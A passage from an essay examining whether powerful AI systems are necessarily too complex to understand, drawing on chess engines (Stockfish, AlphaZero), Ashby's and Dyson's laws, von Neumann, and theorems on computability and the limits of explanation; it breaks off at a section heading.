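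The proof holds only if the designers predict the moves unaided. A reader of the Arbital article objected, correctly in principle, that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its calculations on paper. But modern chess programs can examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, according to Stockfish, the volunteer project behind the leading free chess program. A person working through one position a minute without stopping would need about 950 years to reproduce one second of this. The designers could also get the moves by running a second copy of the program, but that is not unaided prediction.

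The proof also rules out only complete prediction. Chess players can often guess a stronger player's next move, for instance when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Someone with an independent 90 per cent chance of guessing each move would foresee all forty moves of a game only about 1.5 per cent of the time. That person would understand a good deal about the stronger player but could still lose every game.

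The principle does not apply to very simple games. Any adult can learn perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can surprise them by playing it better. But a perfect player is predictable only to people who know perfect play themselves. Thompson's table plays its four-piece endgame perfectly, and two International Masters could not foresee its moves.

So without help, nobody can predict every move of a player stronger than themselves. If "fully analysable" means predictable in this strict sense, the old claim is right about any system that people want because it is better than they are at such a task. But this is true however the system works, so it gives designers no reason to prefer an opaque system to a readable one. They may still be able to say what each part of the system means, explain how it works or prove things about it. Chess programs are a good test, because for decades people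 wrote them entirely by hand.

### An evaluation that people wrote

A typical chess program has two main parts. An evaluation function gives any position a number, which is positive if White is better and negative if Black is. A search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and uses the evaluation function to judge the positions it reaches.

A simplified chess evaluation function, with invented weights, could count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtract Black's total from White's. It could then add 0.5 if only White has both bishops, since two bishops work well together, and 0.3 for each Black pawn that stands behind another on the same file, because such pawns are weak. It could also add 0.05 for each extra move White's pieces have compared with Black's. The same features count against White when Black has the advantage.

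Suppose White has a rook, two bishops and five pawns, worth 16, and Black has a rook, a bishop, a knight and six pawns, worth 17. Two of Black's pawns stand behind others, and White's pieces have 27 moves to Black's 21. Then

evaluation = (16 − 17) + 0.5 + (2 × 0.3) + (6 × 0.05) = +0.4

White is slightly better despite being a pawn down, and anyone can see why. A chess player who thinks the score is wrong can point to the term she disagrees with and change its weight.

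The search is harder to follow. Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions worth +0.4 and −1.2. After B, they lead to +0.1 and +0.2. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so A is worth −1.2 and B is worth +0.1. The program therefore plays B, even though A could have led to the best of the four positions.

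If each side in a chess game has thirty possible moves at every turn, looking ahead two moves for each side produces 810,000 final positions, and looking ahead four produces about 656 billion. Stockfish's developers explain in their guide that a full search would reach a depth of only about eight to ten half-moves (a half-move is one side's move). Their program therefore discards most moves early and looks much further along the promising ones. At a depth of fifty half-moves, the 2022 version considered an average of about 1.5 moves at each turn. Because it discards over 90 per cent of moves, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a simpler search would have found.

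Programmers wrote both parts of this kind of program and could explain each term of the evaluation and each rule for discarding moves. But they could not predict which move the program would choose in a difficult position without running it. The program was outside Michie's human window because it did so much calculation.

Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was the last version of the chess program to rely entirely on a hand-written evaluation. Its developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could hold its own against the human world champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. This was an estimate, not a match result, but nobody seriously doubts that the program was far stronger than any human. A system can therefore be decomposable and better than any person at a difficult task, even though nobody can predict its moves. If the argument from prediction were correct,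 Stockfish 11 would have been worthless to its developers because they knew all its rules, yet they used it to analyse chess.

### What a trained network added

However, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was not the best available. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* records that on 6 August 2020 the project added a small neural network that could evaluate positions instead. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. A typical move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest. Programmers first developed the method for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

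The old evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written down, and developers adjusted the weight of each concept by playing huge numbers of test games. The network started with little more than where the pieces stood. It learned from millions of positions, each labelled with its score from a search of moderate depth. The early networks' training scores came largely from Stockfish itself, so these networks learned partly from the hand-written evaluation they soon surpassed.

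The developers then played the two evaluations against each other. In 60,000 very fast games on a single processor thread, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 92.8 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads, it gained 89.5. Elo points measure the difference in strength between two players. If one player is d points stronger than another, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

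E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players expect 0.5 each. A difference of 92.8 points gives 0.63, which matches the results of the 60,000 games.

| Comparison | Elo difference | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Network against hand-written evaluation, August 2020, one thread | 92.8 | 63.0% |
| The same with twice the time and eight threads | 89.5 | 62.6% |
| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | about 130 | about 68% |
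| Later networks against the old hand-written evaluation | about 250 | about 81% |
| Stockfish in 2023 with the remains of the old evaluation, against the same program without them | about 2 | 50.3% |

The August 2020 tests are unusually good evidence for the claim about practice. Both sides used Stockfish's search, so the difference came from the evaluation. Volunteers had been improving the readable evaluation for more than a decade, whereas the network was new. For comparison, Stockfish's developers reported that the whole program gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, an average that includes the gains from the network. The network won despite searching fewer positions. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, using a network typically halves the number of positions the program can examine each second.

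The size of the gain depends on the conditions. When strong programs start from balanced openings, they draw most of their games, which keeps the Elo difference small even when one is clearly better. In the 40,000-game test, the network won almost five games for each one it lost, but it drew 24,567, so its score was below 63 per cent.

The other differences in the table need more careful interpretation. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version to use the network by default. Doggers reported its lead over Stockfish 11 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, but that figure includes every improvement made between the two releases. Stockfish's developers likewise attributed the gain to the network together with "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". The later gap of 250 points comes from the project's documentation. It overstates how much playing strength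 is lost by using a readable evaluation, because the developers kept improving the network but left the hand-written evaluation as it was in 2020.

Stockfish's developers eventually deleted its hand-written evaluation. NextChessMove, a website that tests new versions of Stockfish, reproduces their explanation in *Remove classical evaluation*. The old evaluation still took up about a quarter of the program's code, but the program used it only in positions that one side was almost certain to win, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. Removing it weakened the program by about two Elo points. The developers had hoped that it might provide useful inputs for the network or the search, but this "did not materialize". The project's documentation dates the removal to August 2023, but it must have happened by 13 July, the date of a change listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*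 (2023) that tidied up after it. Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without the hand-written evaluation.

Human concepts have since returned in a smaller role. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gives its network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and its developers say these make the evaluations more accurate. People chose the inputs, but training still determines what the network does with them. The search is still code that people write and can read, so the strongest free chess program is only partly opaque.

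These tests compared only existing evaluations, so a better readable formula might still match the network. The old evaluation was also less well understood than its readable terms suggest. Its developers adjusted it according to which version won more games, so they could know that a change worked without knowing why. Still, a group of experts worked on a readable evaluation for years, and a new network beat it at once. In chess evaluation, at least, readability limited how well the program played, although it already played much better than any human.

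Some users thought the stronger program was less useful to them. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, a participant posting as Andrea argued that the network was too strong for human players to learn from directly. The terms of the old evaluation corresponded to ideas that chess teachers use, such as the positional principles of the nineteenth-century champion Wilhelm Steinitz. A player could discover interesting patterns by comparing the two evaluations. Andrea said many grandmasters he knew agreed. This is one user's report, but it is a plausible example of a readable system that is worth having for some purposes even though a more capable one exists.

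### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Players could also try to learn from the network itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero became famous in 2017 by beating Stockfish, which still used its hand-written evaluation at the time.

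When AlphaZero's network processes a position, it turns it into a long list of numbers, which we can call z. The researchers represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position. To find useful concepts, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a v with

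v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

where z⁺ comes from a preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. They also kept the entries of v small in total, which tends to make most of them zero and so leaves a simpler concept.

This method can produce many candidate concepts that mean nothing to anyone, so the researchers kept only those they could teach to another, weaker network by showing it example positions. They also discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human games. The remaining concepts were, as far as they could tell, new to human chess and possible to learn.

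Four leading grandmasters then went through three phases: they solved puzzles based on several of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to example puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had 12 or 16 puzzles, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four players improved between the first phase and the last, from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

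The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it also measured how well people can predict a stronger player. The grandmasters at first predicted about a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in these positions, and after a little study they predicted nearly half. The positions were difficult and were chosen because they illustrated unfamiliar ideas, so the grandmasters would presumably do better in ordinary ones. The results fit what remains of the argument from prediction, since people can learn to foresee more of a stronger player's moves, but the grandmasters still missed more than half.

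The evidence that the players learned new concepts is encouraging but thin. With 12 puzzles, one answer changes a player's score by eight percentage points, and the fourth player solved just one more puzzle out of 16. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance that all four improved. They may also have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or realised that the right answer was likely to be a strange-looking move, and comparing the same players before and after cannot rule this out. A later version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, but a larger study with a comparison group would be more convincing than either.

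Even a larger study of this kind would leave most of AlphaZero unexplained. The grandmasters learned from examples and were not told how the network calculates its evaluations. The researchers had also removed every concept they could not teach to another network, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's skill depends on ideas people could not learn.

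## Whether an intelligent system must be too complex to understand

Researchers may have left most of AlphaZero's skill unexplained only because their methods are new. A more pessimistic possibility is that anything so capable is bound to be too complicated for people to understand. Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, took this view of intelligence in general. He listed three laws of AI:

- An effective controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. Dyson credits this law to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.
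- A complex system is its own simplest description, and attempts to describe its behaviour formally only make things more complicated. Dyson credits this to the mathematician John von Neumann.
- If people can understand a system, it is too simple to behave intelligently, and if it behaves intelligently, it is too complicated for them to understand.

The two halves of the third law are logically equivalent. Both are true if the simplest possible intelligent system is more complicated than the most complicated system people can understand. The law therefore compares two levels of complexity, but Dyson doesn't estimate either of them.

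Dyson adds that the law has a loophole, which is that people can build things they don't understand, as Turing had proposed to do by teaching a machine. The law therefore gives no safe comfort to people who think nobody will build a superhuman machine before understanding intelligence. Dyson concludes that provably good AI is a myth and that our relationship with true AI will be a matter of "faith, not proof". This doesn't follow from the loophole, which shows only that people can build a machine without understanding it, not that they have to. People can also prove that a system's answers are correct without understanding them, as with Thompson's chess table.

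Dyson was thinking mainly of systems that have no central program to read. Suppose drivers report their speed to a company in exchange for a live traffic map, and choose their routes by the map. The map starts to direct the traffic, although nobody wrote a plan for where the cars should go.

### Ashby's law

Ashby's law is a theorem about a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator), which Ashby (1956) describes in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. D chooses a row of a table, and R sees the choice and then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and R's goal is to make it *a*.

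| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R had only two of the columns, D could choose a row in which neither contained an a.

Ashby proved a general result for tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If D has r moves and R has c, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, there will be at least three outcomes, however well R plays. In logarithms, this becomes

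V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. Ashby's word for the number of distinct possibilities was "variety", so he called this the law of requisite variety.

Dyson's version is different. Ashby compared the regulator's possible responses with the disturbances it faces, whereas Dyson compares the complexity of a controller with that of the system it controls. The gap is smaller if, as Berrisford (2019) reports in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, Ashby defined a system's complexity as its variety. But a system can be complex in that sense and still be easy to understand. In one of Ashby's exercises, D and R choose whole numbers, the outcome is R − 2D, and R wants it to be 37. The solution is

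R = 37 + 2D

This regulator has a different response to each of infinitely many disturbances, and anyone who can double a number can understand it.

A regulator can also manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances. Ashby extended his theorem to tables in which an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to r/(kc). If k is 4, two responses may be enough to turn eight disturbances into a single outcome, because up to four disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. These two responses are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in quite a complex environment.

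### Von Neumann on machines and their descriptions

Von Neumann was more cautious than Dyson's second law suggests. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 talk in Pasadena, he discussed Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that if a behaviour can be described completely and unambiguously in words, some finite network of idealised neurons can carry it out. Von Neumann wondered whether anyone could describe what the brain does in this way.

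Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. A figure with three straight sides is easy to describe. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides or consist only of a shaded area, and including each of these makes the description longer. Triangles are only a tiny part of what people can recognise by sight. Von Neumann could not say whether a full description of visual resemblance would take thousands of volumes or millions. He thought the simplest description might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

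Von Neumann went further in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He estimated that the visual brain contains about two billion switching elements. It is easier to describe what a simple machine does than to build it, he said, but the opposite may be true of a very complicated one. He cited a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel in support, though he admitted that he was "twisting" it a little.

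Burks knew of no such theorem, so he wrote to Gödel. Gödel guessed that von Neumann meant the result that nobody can define truth for a formal language within that language. This means that describing what a mechanism does sometimes requires more abstract terms than describing the mechanism itself. But Gödel added that the result "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", and that the description of what the mechanism does might well be shorter. He thought von Neumann might have had a better argument in mind, based on the fact that no procedure can predict everything a general-purpose computer will do.

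Dyson turned von Neumann's conjecture about some very complicated systems into the defining characteristic of complexity, and drew a gloomier lesson from it. Von Neumann was comparing an account of everything a machine does with a diagram of its parts and connections. If the diagram is shorter, people who want to understand the machine should start there. Von Neumann still believed that a new logical theory was needed "in order to understand high-complication automata", especially the nervous system, so he presumably didn't think such systems were beyond understanding.

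### An argument for the third law

Dyson states his third law without deriving it from the other two. To reach it, one could argue from three premises:

1. Intelligent behaviour requires a large amount of specific structure.
2. This structure has no description much shorter than itself.
3. People can understand only what has a short description.

Together these premises imply that nobody can understand an intelligent system. Ashby's law gives some support to the premise that intelligence needs a lot of structure, and von Neumann's conjecture supports the premise that this structure has no short description.

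The best reason to think that intelligence needs a lot of structure is that the world is full of particular facts. No formula produces the capital of Mongolia or the plural of "ox", so anything that can talk sensibly about the world must contain a great many such facts. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) discusses a more general reason, the "no free lunch" theorems. A method that learns from limited data has to guess about cases it hasn't seen, and guesses that succeed in some possible worlds fail in others, so a learner must make guesses that suit the world it is in to do well.

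The ability to learn may not require much structure if the world is regular. Salamon and her co-authors point out that a general intelligence that helps with many learning tasks can exist only if those tasks have something in common. A few good assumptions might then be enough for all of them. So the premise that an intelligent system must be too complex to understand is more convincing for the system's knowledge than for its ability to learn or reason.

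### Short programs with enormous products

Salamon and colleagues also give the Manhattan phone book as an example of structure with no short description. No simple edit to the first half of the book will produce the thousands of numbers in the second half. If intelligence is like this, a complete account of it would be about as long as the intelligent system itself.

However, a short program can produce something enormous. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the most successful one. That organism might be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be no greater than the length of the program.

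This measure can differ greatly from the ordinary idea of complexity. Yudkowsky suggests that the whole universe may be less complex than the Earth, because a program that prints only the Earth also has to specify where in the universe to find it.

Machine learning works in a similar way, with a short procedure and a much larger product. In its simplest form, the rule for training a network is

new w = old w − η × (slope of the error at old w)

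where w is a parameter, η is a small fixed number, and the slope is how fast the error rises as w increases. Suppose a model has to learn the price of a theatre ticket and knows only that two tickets cost £6. It predicts a cost of 2w, so its squared error is (2w − 6)², which has a slope of 8w − 24. If w starts at 1 and η is 0.05, the rule changes w to 1.8, then 2.28, then 2.568, and it keeps getting closer to 3. The number 3 does not appear anywhere in the rule. It comes from the data. Someone training a large network can apply the same rule to billions of parameters, and end up with billions of numbers that nobody chose.

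AlphaZero is a clear example because it learned without human games. In principle, the rules of chess, the learning program and a way of generating random numbers are enough to reproduce its network exactly. Together they are far shorter than a list of the network's parameters. Language models are a less clear example because reproducing one also requires the text it learned from, which can be longer than the list of its parameters.

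But people can know how to produce something without knowing how it works. Although Thompson's method of working backwards concisely describes his table's four million entries, it does not explain why the side with the rook should separate its rook from its king. Similarly, people can read all of AlphaZero's learning program without finding out what its network has learned about chess.

The argument for the third law therefore depends on what "description" means. If any program that produces the system counts as a description, AlphaZero's network has a short one, so the second premise is false, at least for chess. If a description has to explain how the system works in terms people can reason with, the second premise might be true, but it then comes very close to assuming the conclusion. Von Neumann's example makes the premise plausible for human vision but does not prove it.

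### Understanding more than one mind can hold

The claim that people can understand only what has a short description is plausible because, by Michie and Johnston's estimate, they can hold only about seven items in mind at once. *The Brain and the Computer* gives another reason for pessimism. It argues that in something as complex as the brain, "function is too deeply encoded in structure" for people to work it out by inspection unless they already know what relationships to look for. The designers of a trained network are in a similar position, since they chose the training procedure but not the relationships the network learned.

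People nevertheless understand many things that they could never hold in mind all at once, often by ignoring most of the detail. Ashby observed that a biologist who watches a bird build a nest does not follow every event in its brain, and he asked when such simplifications are legitimate. Knowledge can be partial and still be "complete in itself". For instance, an even number times any whole number is even, and an odd number times an odd number is odd. These facts leave out nearly everything about multiplication, but they are enough to work out whether any product of whole numbers is odd or even.

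Ashby also gave an example of a machine with five states, a to e. At each step,

a → e, b → b, c → a, d → b, e → e

Someone who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees only three states: K = {a, d}, L = {c} and M = {b, e}. This person can still predict every step, because K always leads to M, L to K, and M to M. Someone who instead groups the states as P = {a, b, c} and Q = {d, e} can't predict what the machine will do, because P sometimes leads to Q and sometimes back to P. A simplification works only if the differences it ignores don't affect which group comes next.

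Computers are designed in layers, each of which hides most of the detail of the one below. A programmer can multiply two numbers without thinking about transistors, and a chip designer doesn't need to know what the numbers are for. A computer with billions of parts can therefore be easier to understand than a much smaller machine without good layers.

Training may not produce such convenient layers. Even if it does, the layers are unlabelled, so researchers have to find a grouping that works. A method that works in one network may not work in a larger one, though Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that some kinds of readability might improve as networks become more capable.

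People can also divide the work of understanding a system, so they are not limited to what one person can remember. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner in detail, but the designers together know what each part does and how it affects the others. The old claim is about a system's designers, so it is reasonable to count what they know as a group. They can also use computers to search for patterns or check long calculations.

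Dividing the work among specialists is harder if the system does not divide neatly into parts. In his Illinois lectures, von Neumann noted that memory appeared to be "nowhere in particular" in the brain. Even after tracing a function to one part of the brain, scientists might remove that part and find that the brain had reorganised itself and could still perform the function. A hundred specialists who each study one part of such a system may learn a great deal and still be unable to explain what it does as a whole. This makes one way of studying the system harder, but it does not prove that every other way will fail.

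### How intelligible is intelligence?

Salamon and colleagues asked how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, and how far they are a collection of special-case tricks. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had said that reaching human level would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the breakthroughs in theory coming before the Manhattan Project. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, by contrast, saw the human mind as more like a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for separate problems.

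The paper connects this question with safety. If intelligence rests on principles people can understand, they may be able to design powerful systems that are transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. Otherwise, AI is more likely to consist of black boxes that are too complicated for proofs.

In theory, a learning program that fits into 100 lines of Python could, with unlimited computing power and enough data, predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. But no real computer has unlimited power, and Salamon and her co-authors accept that this result does not show that an efficient general method would be equally simple. So they looked for evidence in evolution, human culture and the history of AI.

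If intelligence were a collection of tricks, evolution would have to discover each one separately. If it followed general principles, adding more of the same brain tissue might help, just as adding identical circuits can make a parallel computer faster. The paper cites research that found brain size correlated with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (such as octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it was relatively easy to evolve from the flatworm-like ancestor that humans share with cephalopods.

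Some biological evidence points the other way. Nervous systems may have required a coincidence so unlikely that they never evolve on most planets with life. Human brains are much better at vision and navigation than at long mental arithmetic, and people seem to solve unfamiliar problems partly by reusing older abilities, for example by picturing abstract ideas. Evolution may therefore have found specific abilities more easily than general ones, although a collection of specific abilities can come close to general intelligence.

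The evidence from culture is mixed too. Simple ideas such as the scientific method and market economics have made human communities much more capable, but so have specific inventions such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. By the time the paper was written, AI had also advanced through both general ideas, such as networks for reasoning about probabilities, and special tricks. The paper counts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, as one of these tricks.

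Salamon and her co-authors concluded that the evidence "weakly" suggests that methods for designing AI may be relatively intelligible, and they called it "extremely preliminary". That conclusion is fair for the methods, but we can infer much less from their evidence about the systems those methods produce. For example, if larger brains tend to be more intelligent, adding more of the same structure may increase intelligence, but we still wouldn't know what a particular brain has learned or how it uses that knowledge.

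### A simple recipe with contents nobody wrote

Large trained networks have since made this distinction much more important. The same basic training method has produced networks that sort photographs, evaluate chess positions and write text, without developers having to write a separate theory of each subject. This supports the tentative verdict of 2010, at least for the method of learning, although training also involves much trial and error and many technical adjustments.

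The results were not transparent, though. Salamon and her co-authors expected black boxes if AI design turned out to be less intelligible, and thought intelligible design might make transparent systems possible. With trained networks, people can write down the learning procedure but can explain only part of what it produces. The question "How intelligible is intelligence?" therefore has one answer for the learning procedure and another for what it learns.

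The role of computing power is also harder to interpret than the 2010 paper suggests. Developers have made networks much more capable by making them larger and training them on more data. The paper treats progress through the gradual addition of hardware as a sign that intelligence is less intelligible, but treats the link between brain size and intelligence as evidence that intelligence is more intelligible. By these standards, the success of larger networks is evidence both for and against the intelligibility of intelligence.

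A training rule can also be easy to state even if no one knows why it works so well. The rule specifies how to change each parameter, but a designer cannot tell from it which abilities a network will acquire or how the network will implement them.

Dyson's loophole describes these networks well, since their designers built them without fully understanding them. But their success doesn't confirm his third law. Ordinary training doesn't favour readable networks, so we would expect opaque ones even if equally capable readable ones were possible. The simple recipe also gives researchers an advantage over people who study the brain. Nobody can rerun human evolution, but researchers can change the training data or the rule, retrain the network and see what changes.

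## What theorems about computation show

Dyson did not prove his third law, but mathematicians and computer scientists have proved exact limits on what anyone can find out about programs. Each of these theorems rules out something specific, though often less than it first seems to.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about the behaviour of programs, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it ever lends money to a person with no income.

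The proof builds on Turing's 1936 discovery that no method can always tell whether a program will finish or run for ever. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that reads the text of another program, uses the method to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this program would finish only if it didn't finish, so the method can't exist.

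Suppose a bank had a method for telling whether any given program ever lends to a person with no income. To find out whether a program M finishes, someone could write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, lends to everybody. The new program lends to people with no income exactly when M finishes, so the bank's method would show whether M finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the bank cannot have such a method. With small changes, the argument works for any other property of behaviour.

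The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to analyse. The bank's staff can still prove things about their five-variable score. A method can be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know", and programmers can keep to kinds of program that are easy to prove things about.

The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if they find one. The code is easy to follow, but mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to work out whether such a number exists.

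The theorem does not apply to a network that sorts small pictures. Such a network always finishes after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle test them all. But for black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots, the number of possible inputs has 3,011 digits. The obstacle is the amount of computation the analysis requires, which other theorems address.

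### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied programs that are simple to state but seem impossible to predict without running them. His best-known examples are cellular automata that work on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black, and otherwise becomes white. Under rule 30, a cell copies the colour of its left-hand neighbour if the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour were both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the two rules give:

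| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, only two cells are black, and each is that many places from the centre. Anyone can therefore work out that the black cells after 1,024 steps are 1,024 places to the left and right, without going through the steps in between. People have looked for a similar shortcut for the middle column of rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and soon looks random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out the steps.

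In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram explains why such systems surprise people. Engineers start from the behaviour they want, and to get it reliably they use systems whose behaviour they can foresee, a restriction that doesn't apply in nature. But engineers sometimes want a system they can't foresee. Rule 30 can be stated in one sentence, yet nobody could guess its output, which made it useful for generating random numbers. Wolfram's company long used it for this purpose in its software Mathematica.

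In a 2023 essay about ChatGPT, Wolfram came closer to the old claim, arguing that there is a trade-off between what a system can do and how easily people can train it. Training works by finding regularities, and a system that makes full use of its computing power will behave irreducibly, which leaves fewer regularities to find.

Only part of this is proved. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that another simple automaton, rule 110, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Salamon and colleagues also cite a 1967 theorem by Manuel Blum, which limits how far any procedure can speed up other computations. They think it suggests that for some physical processes, the fastest known way to predict the result may always be to let the process run. But the irreducibility of rule 30 is a conjecture, and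 in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a substantial shortcut for computing its middle column. The trade-off between capability and trainability is also a conjecture, and a vaguer one, since it lacks an exact measure of how fully a system uses its power to compute.

Even a proof of irreducibility would only show that a system is not fully predictable. People would still know how rule 30 works, and they can prove things about it. For example, every row from step 2 onwards begins 1, 1, 0, because whenever a row begins that way, the rule makes the next row begin the same way. People likewise knew how chess programs with hand-written evaluations worked, and could prove some things about them, without being able to fully predict their moves.

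### How wrong a short explanation must be

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the model it explains must disagree with the model on at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, any program for the explanation would also compute the model. The explanation's shortest program would then be shorter than the shortest program for the model, yet compute the same function, which is impossible.

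One disagreement between an explanation and the system may not matter much. Suppose a bank uses its five-variable score for all ten million of its customers, but reverses the decision for 1,000 of them chosen at random. A complete description of this system must include the list of exceptions, which takes about 14,700 bits even in the most compact form. An explanation that leaves out the list needs perhaps a few hundred bits and is right about 99.99 per cent of customers. But if the only exception is a secret account number for which the system approves any loan, an explanation that misses it could lose the bank a lot of money. Rao's theorem applies equally to both cases.

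*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that reaching 90 or even 99 per cent accuracy may take far less information than reaching 100 per cent, and that Kolmogorov complexity does not naturally express this. Rate-distortion theory is a better tool, since it describes how short a description can be for a given amount of allowed error.

Even a random function has useful approximations. A table of a million yes-or-no answers, each decided by a coin toss, takes about a million bits to describe exactly. Someone who stores the first 900,000 answers and guesses the rest will be right about 95 per cent of the time. This example disproves Rao's claim that any explanation of a random function must be wrong at least a quarter of the time unless it is almost as long as the function.

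For such a table, rate-distortion theory gives the shortest possible description as a share of the full length. If the description is right with frequency p, where p is at least ½, the share is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to about 19 per cent of the full length for 75 per cent accuracy, 53 per cent for 90 per cent accuracy and 92 per cent for 99 per cent accuracy, so the last few points of accuracy add a lot of length. A random table is the hardest case. A model that has learned regularities should be easier to approximate, though nobody can say in general how much easier.

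Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance as well. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that someone could use the explanation to calculate, as precisely as they liked, the probability of every output the model might give. Leaving out some smaller terms, their result is

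average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

with everything in bits. The surprise is −log₂ Q, where Q is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a good model has a low surprise. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a code for the right answer. Someone who can calculate the model's probabilities can give short codes to likely answers and longer codes to unlikely ones, so that the right answer takes about −log₂ Q bits, where Q is the probability the model gives it. The explanation and these bits are together enough to reproduce the answer, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that outputs it.

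But the theorem may not require a very long explanation. Suppose the right answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's average surprise is 4,000 bits. The explanation then needs about 6,000 bits, or 750 characters at eight bits each, which is shorter than many emails. The minimum is never much longer than the answer itself, because a program can just print the answer. For a yes-or-no loan decision, the theorem requires almost no explanation. It is more restrictive for large images, but for a chatbot whose answers people can read, it does not show that a faithful explanation would be too long to read.

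Suzuki and Wang accept that the complexity of a realistic environment is practically impossible to calculate, and they leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. The advice is sensible, but mainly because complete explanations of large models are hard to find. Their theorem doesn't prove that none exist.

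### The cost of answering a question

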